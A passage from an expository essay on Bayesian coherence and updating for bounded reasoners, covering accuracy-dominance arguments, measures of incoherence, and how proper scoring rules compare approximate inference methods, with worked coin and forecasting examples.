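2. A strictly proper scoring rule measures inaccuracy. (It must also be continuous, and add up the penalties for separate claims.)
3. A rational agent does not hold credences that are certain to be less accurate than some alternative.
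4. Every incoherent set of credences is certain to be less accurate than some coherent set, and no coherent set is certain to be less accurate than anything.

It follows that a rational agent's credences are coherent.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, its Brier penalties are 0.16 for A and 0.36 for not-A, a total of 0.52. If A is false, the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would give a total of 0.50 either way, so the agent could have done better without knowing anything about A.

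This always works, and the reason is geometric. Each pair of credences is a point on a graph, with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis. The truth is either the corner (1, 0) or the corner (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The Brier total is the squared distance from the agent's point to the true corner. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving an incoherent point perpendicularly onto the line reduces its squared distance to both corners by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02 in this example.

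The other half of the theorem follows from propriety, which means that a coherent agent expects a lower penalty from its own credences than from any others. If some alternative had a lower penalty whatever happened, the agent would expect a lower penalty from that alternative, which contradicts propriety.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win and the agent gives each a credence of 1/3. Under absolute error its total penalty is 4/3, while an agent that gives every horse a credence of 0 has a penalty of only 1. So under that measure the coherent agent is certain to do worse. Joyce defends the premise in *Accuracy and Coherence* by arguing, roughly, that evidence could make any coherent credences the right ones, as knowing that the race is a fair lottery would for credences of 1/3, so a measure of accuracy should not rule them out in advance.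 That seems a good reason to reject absolute error. A sceptic can still answer that Joyce assumes credences should match known chances, which are already coherent.

A second objection is that an agent shouldn't always adopt the credences that are certain to beat its own. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. His penalty is 0.68 however the coin lands. The coherent pairs that are certain to have a lower penalty all put heads between about 0.42 and 0.58, which contradicts what he knows. Joyce replied that calling one option worse than another doesn't recommend the other: "I do not praise Franco when I say that Hitler was worse". Joshua should move to 0.2 and 0.8. That pair isn't certain to beat his present one, since its penalty is 1.28 if the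 coin lands heads, but its expected penalty given the known chance is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for an even split.

### The expected accuracy of updating

Avoiding credences that are certain to be less accurate than some alternative is not enough to justify Bayesian updating, because once the coin has landed heads, any coherent credence that it is biased meets that requirement, even 0.01. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace justified updating by comparing plans before the evidence arrives. They kept the premises about accuracy and strict propriety, and added that a rational agent chooses the plan with the best expected accuracy according to its present credences. Under these premises, the agent plans to condition on the evidence.

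To prove this, we can write a plan's expected penalty as a weighted sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence, since the plan assigns a credence to each. The term for heads is the expected penalty of the planned credence given that the coin lands heads. The agent's present credence in the biased coin, conditional on heads, is 0.615, so by strict propriety, planning to have exactly 0.615 minimises that term. The same reasoning gives 0.286 for tails.

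| Plan for the credence that the coin is biased | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.615 after heads, 0.286 after tails (Bayes' rule) | 0.225 |
| 0.75 after heads, 0.286 after tails | 0.237 |
| 0.5 whatever happens | 0.250 |

Like the Dutch book theorem, this result assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that, in general, the most accurate plan is to condition on the fact that one has learned E. This can differ from conditioning on E itself, as it does for the contestant choosing between doors.

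The agent also judges the plans by its own prior, so even an agent with a foolish prior will expect conditioning on it to work best. When all the agent's hypotheses are false, getting closer to the posterior can be the wrong aim. More important for a bounded agent, the expected penalties don't account for the computation each plan requires. Conditioning beats every alternative in a comparison that includes plans the agent can't carry out.

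### An ideal nobody can meet

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a person cannot be required to carry out a chain of reasoning that their mind cannot execute, just as they cannot be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand. If he is right, people and other bounded agents are not obliged to be fully coherent or to update exactly.

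One answer is to use the Bayesian ideal as a standard of evaluation without requiring anyone to meet it. This removes the impossible demand, but almost everyone still counts as irrational almost all the time. To be useful to a bounded agent, the ideal must also distinguish better ways of falling short from worse ones.

In 1996 Lyle Zynda suggested that coherence can guide belief even if no one can achieve it, just as a specification for a cylindrical part guides a machinist. No lathe can cut a perfect cylinder, but the specification determines which parts are better and gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the machine. The analogy depends on rounder parts working better, so someone has to show that more nearly coherent credences work better too.

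Thorstad instead applies his standard directly to the options an agent has, for example by requiring the most accurate method available to it. Jennifer Carr had objected that there is no principled way to decide which limits should count, since slow processing seems to excuse an agent while wishful thinking does not. Thorstad proposes counting only the limits set by the agent's cognitive architecture, such as its working memory capacity. A mind with that architecture could have reasoned without wishful thinking, so wishful thinking is no excuse. He accepts that the exact line is open to dispute. On this approach, an agent should use Bayesian methods only if their results justify it.

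### Distance from the nearest coherent credences

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, supplied part of what Zynda's analogy lacked. They measure incoherence as the divergence between an agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones, where the chosen scoring rule determines the measure of divergence. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have an incoherence of 0.02, the squared distance to 0.5 and 0.5.

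They then proved that moving straight towards the nearest coherent point improves accuracy whatever the truth is, even if the agent stops on the way. This requires a scoring rule that is convex as well as strictly proper, as the Brier score is. At 0.55 and 0.55 the penalty is 0.505 either way. The sure loss from a Dutch book also shrinks. At 0.6 and 0.6 the agent will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets worth $1 together, and at 0.55 and 0.55 it will pay $1.10.

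Making credences coherent can raise the penalty, depending on which coherent pair replaces them. Credences of 0.05 in A and 0.95 in not-A are coherent, but if A is true, their Brier penalty is 1.805, more than three times the penalty for 0.6 and 0.6. Suppose instead that the credences start at 0.9 and 0.3. Moving to the nearest coherent pair under the Brier score, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the penalty by 0.02 whichever claim is true. People usually fix probabilities that don't add up to 1 by dividing each by their total, which here gives 0.75 and 0.25. If A is true, this raises the penalty from 0.10 to 0.125.

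By a theorem from 2024, the incoherence of a set of credences equals the largest gain in accuracy that some alternative set is certain to deliver, so lower incoherence means a smaller guaranteed gain is available. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, that gain is 0.02, which comes from switching to 0.5 and 0.5. No alternative can guarantee more, because it would then be certain to be more accurate than 0.5 and 0.5, and no alternative is certain to be more accurate than a coherent pair.

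Incoherence therefore measures how much guaranteed accuracy an agent misses out on. Concluding that less incoherence is always better requires a further principle, *Graded Accuracy Dominance*, which holds that an agent that misses out on less guaranteed accuracy is in some sense better than one that misses out on more. So far, the principle rests on an intuition about choice. Someone who takes an option that is certain to be 90 units worse than another seems a poorer decision-maker than someone who forgoes a sure gain of 1 unit, even if the second person might end up with less. Nobody has proved the principle, and it is equivalent to the claim that every difference in incoherence bears on which agent is better.

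Even if the principle is true, it may matter little in practice. For someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, incoherence accounts for 0.02 of a penalty of 0.52. The other 0.50 comes from not knowing whether A is true, and only evidence can reduce it.

Evidence can also make the nearest coherent credences a bad target. In Konek's example, Joshua uses his credence in heads to choose between two gambles. One pays 3 units if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With his credence of 0.2 he takes the second, which is worth 4.6 on average at the true chance of heads, 0.2. If he moves to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, he switches to the first, which is worth 3.8. His credences are now immune to Dutch books, but he makes a worse choice. To fix this, Konek measures the practical value of credences by how well they guide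 decisions. Strictly proper scores can measure this as well as accuracy. If the scores used for accuracy and for guidance are similar enough, some route towards coherence always improves both.

### How luck can change the ranking

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that when two agents update on the same evidence, the way a coin happens to land should not change which of them is less incoherent. He constructs a case in which it does. Two agents have opinions about a coin's unknown chance θ of landing tails. The first spreads its belief in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), which adds up to infinity, and the second in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which adds up to π. Coherence requires a total of 1, so the first agent is much further off. Each agent then multiplies its belief by the likelihood of what it sees. After tails, the totals are infinity and π/2, so the first agent is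 still the more incoherent. After heads, they are 1 and π/2, so the first agent is coherent and the second is not.

The weak point is that neither agent divides by the probability of the evidence. If the coherent agent in the earlier coin example skipped that step, its credences would add up to 0.65 after one head, so the rule by itself makes coherent agents incoherent. Babic replies that dividing would erase the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to compare. An approximate Bayesian can answer that an agent should erase its incoherence when it can.

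But the same worry arises with ordinary division and finite totals. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall and 0.5 that it won't. It also has a credence of 0.3 that the barometer will fall and rain will follow, and 0.3 that it will fall and the day will stay dry. These last two should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 0.6. For a barometer that doesn't fall, its credences are 0.25 for rain and 0.25 for a dry day, which correctly add up to 0.5. The incoherence over all six credences is about 0.004. If the barometer falls, Bayesian updating divides each 0.3 by 0.5, leaving the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day. Its incoherence is then 0.02, about five times what it was before. If the barometer doesn't fall, updating leaves the agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent.

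The agent's credences about a falling barometer were flawed from the start, and the evidence only made the flaw matter more. Scoring the agent's conditional credences too, or averaging over the evidence it might receive, would allow for this. The agent could also repair its credences before updating, though Babic points out that dividing by the total doesn't work when the total is infinite, and that statisticians routinely use such priors. The example does show that incoherence at one moment doesn't reliably predict incoherence later.

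### When coherence costs accuracy

In *The Accuracy–Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition* (2024), Thorstad argues that bounded agents often have to give up some accuracy to become more coherent. One of his examples is a rule for judging which of two cities is larger. *Take the best* goes through a list of cues, such as having an airport, from the most reliable to the least, and stops at the first cue that favours one city. It never produces a cycle of judgments, but one unusual cue can mislead it. A more cautious version stops only when one city is two cues ahead. Suppose three cities score as follows:

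| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious rule puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, three judgments that cannot all be true. It puts C above A because C leads on the first two cues and the comparison stops there.

Switching between methods has a similar effect. Someone who shops each week for Aunt Edna might think hard once about which cereal she would prefer, rely on memory for months, and then think again. If the old favourite has shrunk and become more expensive over those months, the new judgment will contradict last week's, even though the cereals haven't changed since last week. A cruder rule applied every week could avoid the contradiction by giving the same wrong answer each time.

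These cases seem to conflict with De Bona and Staffel's theorem that some more coherent credences are always more accurate. Thorstad argues that the conflict is only apparent, because the theorem compares finished credences, while the tradeoff concerns the processes that produce them. A better set of credences exists, but the agent needs a process to find it, and the processes it has the resources to run may make it less accurate elsewhere.

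The examples show that such a tradeoff is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Thorstad does not measure the cautious rule's accuracy. He argues that it is probably better because, as the required lead grows, the rule turns into counting cues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression.

A defender of coherence can also suggest using the most accurate process available and then making its output coherent. For a single pair of credences, this takes a little arithmetic and always improves accuracy, provided the agent moves towards the nearest coherent pair. For a large set of beliefs it may be infeasible, since even deciding whether the set is coherent is NP-hard. Thorstad doesn't object to caring about coherence at that later stage, but doubts that it should take priority over everything else. That seems right for an agent that aims for accuracy,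 because it should fix incoherence when doing so takes little computation, and otherwise use its computation for whatever lowers its expected penalty most.

### Comparing an agent with its ideal counterpart

The distance to the nearest coherent credences ignores evidence. A fuller measure would compare a person's credences with those of a perfect reasoner who has the same evidence. Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that sometimes there is no such reasoner. He starts from an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda. About 80% of participants judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. Suppose a participant reads the study, learns that she reasons badly about probability, and sensibly starts to defer to experts. Her new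 evidence includes the fact that she is not ideally rational. An ideal reasoner cannot know this about itself, because it would be false.

Daoust objects that restricting the comparison to coherence, which requires no particular evidence, would leave out updating, the rule most in need of a defence. An alternative is to imagine a perfect adviser who knows all the agent's failings, but that adviser might well recommend quick rules of thumb over Bayes' rule.

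An agent could also try to satisfy as many of the ideal's requirements as possible, but this can make its beliefs less accurate. Suppose the evidence makes the chance of P exactly 0.5, but the agent is stuck at a credence of 0.6. If it sets its credence in not-P to 0.4 to be coherent, its expected total Brier score is 0.52. If it sets that credence to 0.5 instead, it is incoherent, but its expected total is 0.51 (lower is better). The coherent pair scores worse because it adds a second error to match the one the agent can't correct.

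Daoust concludes that comparing an agent with an ideal counterpart works in many cases and fails in some. It fails only when there is evidence about the agent's own rationality. In a problem like the coin, where the hypotheses concern only the coin and the evidence is a list of tosses, the exact posterior is well defined no matter how badly the agent reasons.

### What it takes to approximate a computation

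Cognitive scientists say that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, but the meaning of "approximates" is not obvious. Levy, in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, suggests that the word normally fits only if at least one of two conditions holds: someone is deliberately using a method that takes less computation to get near the right answer, or the method does get near it, typically as near as one likes under known conditions. A physicist who runs a long simulation usually meets both conditions.

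In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by executing another, and finds problems with each. His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In the model, people mentally simulate the tower and count how often it collapses, but they run "only one or a few samples", and the data fit between three and seven. Engineers call this method an approximation because it becomes very accurate with thousands of runs. Levy says that calling the mind approximately Bayesian for using the same method mistakes the accuracy the algorithm can reach for the accuracy people achieve with a few samples.

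Some researchers reply that drawing a few samples may be the best use of a limited brain. Levy answers that this changes the subject from whether people's beliefs fit the evidence to whether they use their effort well. He would keep the exact Bayesian standard for the first question.

Proper scores can be used to judge closeness without settling what "approximates" means, because they apply to any probability an agent reports, whether or not anyone intended it as an approximation. If an agent reports the share of *n* independent simulations in which the tower fell, its expected Brier score is the floor multiplied by 1 + 1/*n*. Suppose the exact probability is 0.7, so the floor is 0.21. With 100 simulations the expected score is 0.212, which is close to the floor. With five it is 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.250 that an agent gets by always answering 0.5. If the exact probability is 0.9,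 however, five simulations give 0.108, far better than 0.250. Whether a few samples are enough therefore depends on the problem, and working it out this way requires the exact probability, which a bounded agent usually doesn't have.

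## How average scores measure distance from a posterior nobody has computed

We can find out which of two agents is closer to the exact Bayesian answer without knowing the answer. We score both agents on outcomes from the process that answer describes, then subtract one average score from the other.

Suppose an evaluator has a large bag of coins, half of them fair and half biased to land heads 80% of the time. In each round she draws a coin, tosses it three times in front of the agents, asks each agent for the probability of heads on the fourth toss, and then makes that toss. For simplicity, she keeps only the rounds that began with three heads. About 80% of the coins in those rounds are biased, so in the long run the fourth toss lands heads in 74.1% of those rounds. This is the posterior predictive probability from the earlier coin example, and the outcomes will follow it whether or not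 anyone has calculated it.

### Why the floor cancels

An agent's average score over many rounds approaches its expected score, which is the floor plus the divergence between its forecast and the posterior predictive. The floor depends only on how uncertain the outcome is given the evidence, so it is the same for every agent that saw the same three tosses. If two agents report a and b when the correct probability is p, then

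$$S(a,p)-S(b,p)=\big[\text{floor}+D(a,p)\big]-\big[\text{floor}+D(b,p)\big]=D(a,p)-D(b,p)$$

where D is the divergence. The evaluator can estimate the left side from the reports and the outcomes alone. The right side is the difference between the agents' divergences from the posterior predictive. If she keeps all the rounds, p and the floor vary with the first three tosses, but the floor still cancels within each round. The difference in average scores then estimates the difference in average divergence.

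*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for the log score. The expected log score, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy, differs from the expected divergence only by the floor, which no agent can influence, so both rank agents identically. Researchers can estimate the expected log score directly from test data, but estimating the divergence also requires an estimate of the floor.

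The agents must have the same evidence. An agent that could read a label on each coin would say 0.8 for biased coins and 0.5 for fair ones, for an expected Brier score of 0.178. That is better than the 0.192 of an agent that reasons perfectly from the three tosses, but the advantage comes from the label, not better reasoning.

### The exact answer has the best expected log score

The same reasoning identifies the best possible agent over a whole range of problems. Suppose the evaluator draws a hypothesis h from the prior π, then draws data c and a next outcome y from the process that h describes. An agent sees c and reports a distribution q(y | c). Its expected log score is

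$$L(q)=\sum_h \pi(h)\sum_{c,y}P(c\mid h)\,P(y\mid h)\,\big[-\ln q(y\mid c)\big]$$

This assumes that, once h is fixed, the data carry no further information about y, as with repeated tosses of one coin. The agent doesn't see h, so the logarithm doesn't depend on it and we can sum over h first. By Bayes' rule, π(h)P(c | h) equals P(c)P(h | c), which gives

$$\sum_h \pi(h)\,P(c\mid h)\,P(y\mid h)=P(c)\sum_h P(h\mid c)\,P(y\mid h)=P(c)\,p(y\mid c)$$

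Here p(y | c) is the posterior predictive, because it averages the hypotheses' predictions with the posterior as weights. The expected score becomes

$$L(q)=\sum_c P(c)\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\ln q(y\mid c)\Big]$$

The bracket is the expected log score for reporting q when p is correct, which is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. The agent's report affects only the divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. So the exact posterior predictive has the lowest expected log score, and an agent can match it only by giving the same forecast for every set of data that can occur. For any other agent,

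$$L(q)-L(p)=\sum_c P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the theorem for models that predict the next item in a sequence. They note that the theorem identifies the best function but doesn't show that any particular system can represent or learn that function. Any other strictly proper scoring rule has the same optimum, with its own floor and divergence replacing the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

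The evaluator can also score credences about the hypotheses themselves, since she knows which one she drew. The best report is then the posterior. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* to train neural networks to output posteriors. They need only a program that simulates hypotheses and data together, even if it can't calculate the probability of what it produces.

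### Scoring two shortcuts

Two agents avoid the full calculation. After three heads, one assumes the more likely hypothesis is true and says 0.80. The other ignores the tosses and says 0.65, the probability of heads for a coin drawn at random from the bag.

| Forecast for the fourth toss | Expected Brier score | Brier divergence | Expected log score | Log divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.741 (exact) | 0.1919 | 0 | 0.572 | 0 |
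| 0.80 (likelier hypothesis) | 0.1953 | 0.0035 | 0.582 | 0.010 |
| 0.65 (ignores the tosses) | 0.2002 | 0.0083 | 0.591 | 0.019 |

Both rules rank the agents the same way. An evaluator who couldn't do the Bayesian calculation would see two averages, near 0.195 and 0.200, and could correctly conclude that adopting the likelier hypothesis comes closer to the exact answer than ignoring the evidence. But she would need many tosses, because the averages differ by less than 0.005 while the penalty for a single toss can be anything from 0.04 to 0.64.

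### How many outcomes it takes

Take the difference between the two agents' Brier scores on one toss. If the toss lands heads it is (1 − b)² − (1 − a)², and if it lands tails it is b² − a². These two values are 2|a − b| apart. A quantity that takes one of two values a distance d apart, with probabilities p and 1 − p, has a standard deviation of d√(p(1 − p)). The average difference over n independent tosses therefore has a standard error of

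$$\frac{2\,|a-b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt n}$$

The expected difference is (b − p)² − (a − p)², which factorises into (b − a)(a + b − 2p). Setting its size equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(a+b-2p)^2}$$

For forecasts of 0.80 and 0.65 this is about 3,000 outcomes. Only 32% of rounds begin with three heads, so the evaluator would have to play about 9,300 rounds. The number is large because comparing the two Brier averages amounts to checking whether the coins landed heads more than 72.5% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and the correct frequency is only slightly higher, at 74.1%. With the log score, the evaluator would need even more outcomes for these forecasts, about 5,600.

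When one of the agents is exact, a equals p and the formula becomes

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

where q is the other agent's forecast. Separating 0.80 from the exact answer takes just under 900 outcomes, and separating 0.65 from it takes about 370. A forecast of 0.75, which misses by 0.009, takes about 39,000. Halving the error quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it.

With 3,000 outcomes, the better shortcut has the lower average score about 98% of the time, but the observed difference exceeds two standard errors, a modest threshold, only about half the time. With 100 outcomes, the better shortcut has the lower average only 64% of the time, so a small test can easily rank agents in the wrong order.

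Scoring both agents on the same tosses greatly reduces the number needed, because an unexpected tail raises both penalties. On separate sets of tosses, each agent would need about 15,000. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses a more cautious rule for log scores. It puts an interval of two standard errors on each side of each method's average and declares a winner only if the intervals don't overlap. This rule ignores that the scores rise and fall together, and for the two shortcuts' Brier scores it would require about 26,500 outcomes, nine times as many as the formula gives. The rule is safe when test data are plentiful, but it wastes scarce data.

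### Where the outcomes come from

The evaluator has to draw a new coin for every round. If she instead draws one coin, tosses it thousands of times and scores the same forecasts on every toss, the exact Bayesian answer no longer scores best.

| Forecast | Brier score if the coin is biased | Brier score if the coin is fair | Average over coins that gave three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.741 | 0.163 | 0.308 | 0.192 |
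| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.195 |
| 0.65 | 0.183 | 0.273 | 0.200 |

The best of the three forecasts is 0.80 if the coin is biased and 0.65 if it is fair. The exact answer comes second in both cases and wins only on average, because it is a compromise between two possibilities that the three tosses could not separate. Scores from a single coin measure distance from that coin's probability of heads, which three tosses cannot determine.

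Deshpande and colleagues found the same effect in a standard statistical problem. They generated ten data points from a straight line with random noise, calculated the exact posterior for the line, and compared it with approximations they had deliberately widened. On 10,000 new points from the same line, two of the widened approximations had clearly better log scores than the exact posterior, even though a narrower approximation was closer to it. The statistical model was correct, so the effect arose because ten points had left the posterior predictive some distance from the true line. Deshpande and colleagues expect the effect to fade with more data, unless none of the hypotheses is true. They conclude that researchers should not use test log scores to compare approximations to a posterior.

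That conclusion is right for a single fixed environment, which most test sets provide, but it doesn't apply when the evaluator can draw a new environment from the prior each time, as in a simulation. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, did this for a model that ecologists use to estimate an animal's diet from chemical traces in its tissue. The usual way to get the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method that gets closer to the exact answer the longer it runs, and it takes minutes to hours for this model. The researchers instead trained neural networks on millions of simulated datasets to output the posterior directly, using the log score as the penalty.

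They then simulated 400 test datasets with known diets and scored both methods against the true proportions. Their measure, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "is the proportion below x?". For the model's usual settings, the networks' average score was 3% to 4% worse than MCMC's, but the networks were over 3,000 times faster. Both averages include the same floor, which makes up much of the total, so the excess is a larger share of the part that reasoning can reduce. For most of the tests, Parnell and colleagues simulated 200,000 datasets from the prior and kept the 100 that looked most like real data. Selecting datasets by how they look doesn't change the answer that the methods are trying to approximate, just as keeping only the rounds with three heads doesn't, but selecting them by the true diet would have.

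### What the averages leave unknown

Subtracting one agent's average score from another's cancels the floor, but the difference doesn't show how far either agent is from the exact answer. An agent that correctly says 0.72 expects a Brier score of about 0.20, and an agent that says 0.55 about something the evidence makes certain gets about the same score. Better reasoning could bring the second agent's score to zero but couldn't improve the first agent's expected score.

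Expected scores still bound an agent's divergence from the posterior. The divergence can't exceed the agent's expected score, because the posterior's own expected score is never below zero. It also can't be smaller than the gap between the agent's expected score and a better agent's. For the agent that says 0.65, these limits put the Brier divergence between 0.005 and 0.200, and the true value is 0.008. A stronger competitor raises the lower limit, so it is worth including the best available method in any comparison, even if it is too slow for ordinary use.

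An average score is also a poor guide to single cases, because one agent can be closer to the posterior predictive than another on average and still be further from it on half the questions. On any one question the evaluator sees a single outcome, and if the event happens, that rules out only a forecast of 0. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) studies AI agents that work through a task in many steps and state after each step how likely they are to succeed in the end. It defines the correct probability as the share of runs that would succeed if the agent were restarted many times from the same point. An evaluator can do this for a software task, though it takes many times the computation. She can't rerun an election, so there she has only averages over many questions.

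Their score adds up the penalties from all the steps, with fixed positive weights, and is strictly proper for the whole series of forecasts. But all fifty forecasts in a fifty-step run are scored against the same outcome, so an evaluator should count tasks rather than forecasts when she calculates the standard error of an average.

### Scoring predictions in sequence

So far each agent has made one forecast per coin. It could instead forecast every toss, updating as it goes. The product of its forecasts is then a single probability for the whole sequence and, as in the earlier example of three heads, the log scores of the steps add up to the log score of that probability:

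$$-\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Any method of forecasting one step at a time assigns a probability to every possible sequence of a given length, and these probabilities add up to 1. An agent that begins at 0.65 and then always adopts the likelier hypothesis gives three heads a probability of 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.416, compared with the exact agent's 0.3185. It must therefore give some other sequences a lower probability than the exact agent does. For two heads followed by a tail, it gives 0.104, while the exact agent gives 0.127. No agent can beat the exact one on every sequence, and the exact agent has the best expected total score over coins drawn from the bag.

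The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach to statistics on this kind of scoring in 1984 and called it *prequential*, from "predictive sequential". It judges a forecaster by comparing the forecasts issued with the outcomes that followed. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he traces the idea to meteorology, where researchers had developed proper scoring rules and ways of checking sequences of forecasts. The approach resembles cross-validation, in which a statistician repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that a prequential forecaster, by contrast, predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later data to predict earlier data.

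If two Bayesian agents start from different sets of hypotheses, the difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. Dawid and Musio (2014) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* that Bayesians use this number to compare statistical models. They also allow other proper rules in place of the log score. If each step's rule is strictly proper, then so is the total, meaning that only the correct distribution over whole sequences has the best expected total.

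The sample-size formula assumed independent tosses, but successive forecasts usually depend on one another, and both p and the floor change at every step. Dawid and Musio show that the comparison still works. If one of the two forecasters is exact, the difference between their total scores is the other's accumulated divergence plus noise, and the noise has an expected change of zero at every step, whatever has happened before. Under reasonable conditions, the divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise only roughly with its square root, so the exact forecaster eventually takes the lead and keeps it.

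### When every single prediction is right

An agent can forecast the next toss perfectly and still have the wrong credences behind the forecast. Suppose an agent has somehow become certain that the coin lands heads 74.1% of the time. After three heads it gives the same forecast as the exact agent, so no score on the fourth toss can separate them. They differ about two tosses taken together:

| Next two tosses | Exact agent | Agent certain of 74.1% |
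|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.563 | 0.549 |
| One head, one tail | 0.355 | 0.384 |
| Two tails | 0.081 | 0.067 |

The exact agent thinks two matching tosses are more likely, because both depend on which coin this is. The other agent's log divergence is zero for one toss, 0.003 for two and 0.094 for ten. Wen and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the divergence for joint predictions of many outcomes approaches the divergence between the agent's credences about the hypotheses and the posterior. Joint predictions can therefore reveal wrong credences when single predictions do not.

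Joint predictions also determine how an agent learns. If the fourth toss lands tails, the exact agent lowers its forecast of heads on the fifth to 0.686, which is its joint probability of a tail and then a head divided by its probability of a tail. The agent that is certain of the coin's bias stays at 0.741. Prequential scoring detects this mistake because the total log score is the score of a joint prediction. A test that scores single predictions separately, from agents that have stopped learning, does not detect it. An agent with little memory has the same problem if it stores only the number 0.741 and discards the tosses, because it can't work out how far to move its forecast after the next toss.

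The difference affects decisions too. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice between a coin known to be fair and a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, because one toss shows whether to keep using it. An agent that knows only that each coin has a 50% chance of heads has no reason to prefer the second.

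To see whether this matters for neural networks, they generated random yes-or-no classification problems and trained several kinds of system on each. They then measured how far each system's predictions were from those of someone who knew how the problem had been generated. Exact Bayesian inference would have been the best possible method, but it was infeasible.

| Method | Divergence, one prediction | Divergence, ten joint predictions |
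|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (randomly switches off parts of the network) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with a fixed random function added to each network | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| MCMC over the networks' parameters | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost equally well on single predictions, but MCMC and the modified ensemble do much better than the others on ten predictions at once. The ordinary ensemble and dropout, two popular ways of estimating uncertainty, hardly improve on a single network there. Osband and colleagues then had every system except MCMC, which was too slow, choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. Systems with better joint predictions earned more reward, while the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to reward.

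According to Wen and colleagues, *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) reported that in practice joint log scores depend almost entirely on the single predictions, and proposed measuring the predicted correlations instead. Joint scores can still be useful, depending on which predictions the evaluator combines. For example, a test might ask for a joint prediction about tosses of ten coins, picked at random with repeats allowed from a bag of 1,000 coins with different unknown biases. The same coin is picked more than once in only about 4% of such tests. In the rest, an agent that treats all tosses as independent gives exactly the right answer, even though it would never learn anything about a coin by tossing it.

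This example comes from Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. Asking about the same coin ten times would reveal that agent's mistake but miss the opposite one, which is to assume that all the coins share one bias. Osband and colleagues suggest picking two inputs at random and building each test of ten predictions from repeats of those two. In a simple statistical model with five or more input variables, 10,000 joint predictions at random inputs barely separated the best possible agent from one that always predicted 1/2, while ten predictions built from pairs separated them clearly. They acknowledge that someone could design an agent that does well on pairs and badly on larger groups.

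## Methods of approximate inference and how their errors are measured

Statisticians and AI researchers have three main ways to approximate a posterior. They can draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probability, look for the closest match in a family of simple distributions, or train a neural network to turn data directly into an answer. Given the hardness results, nobody can expect any of these methods to be fast and accurate on every problem, so users have to measure the error themselves. They can score forecasts against outcomes, but many posteriors concern quantities that nobody observes, such as the true rate of a disease in a region, and users have to check those posteriors by simulation.

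### Drawing hypotheses at random

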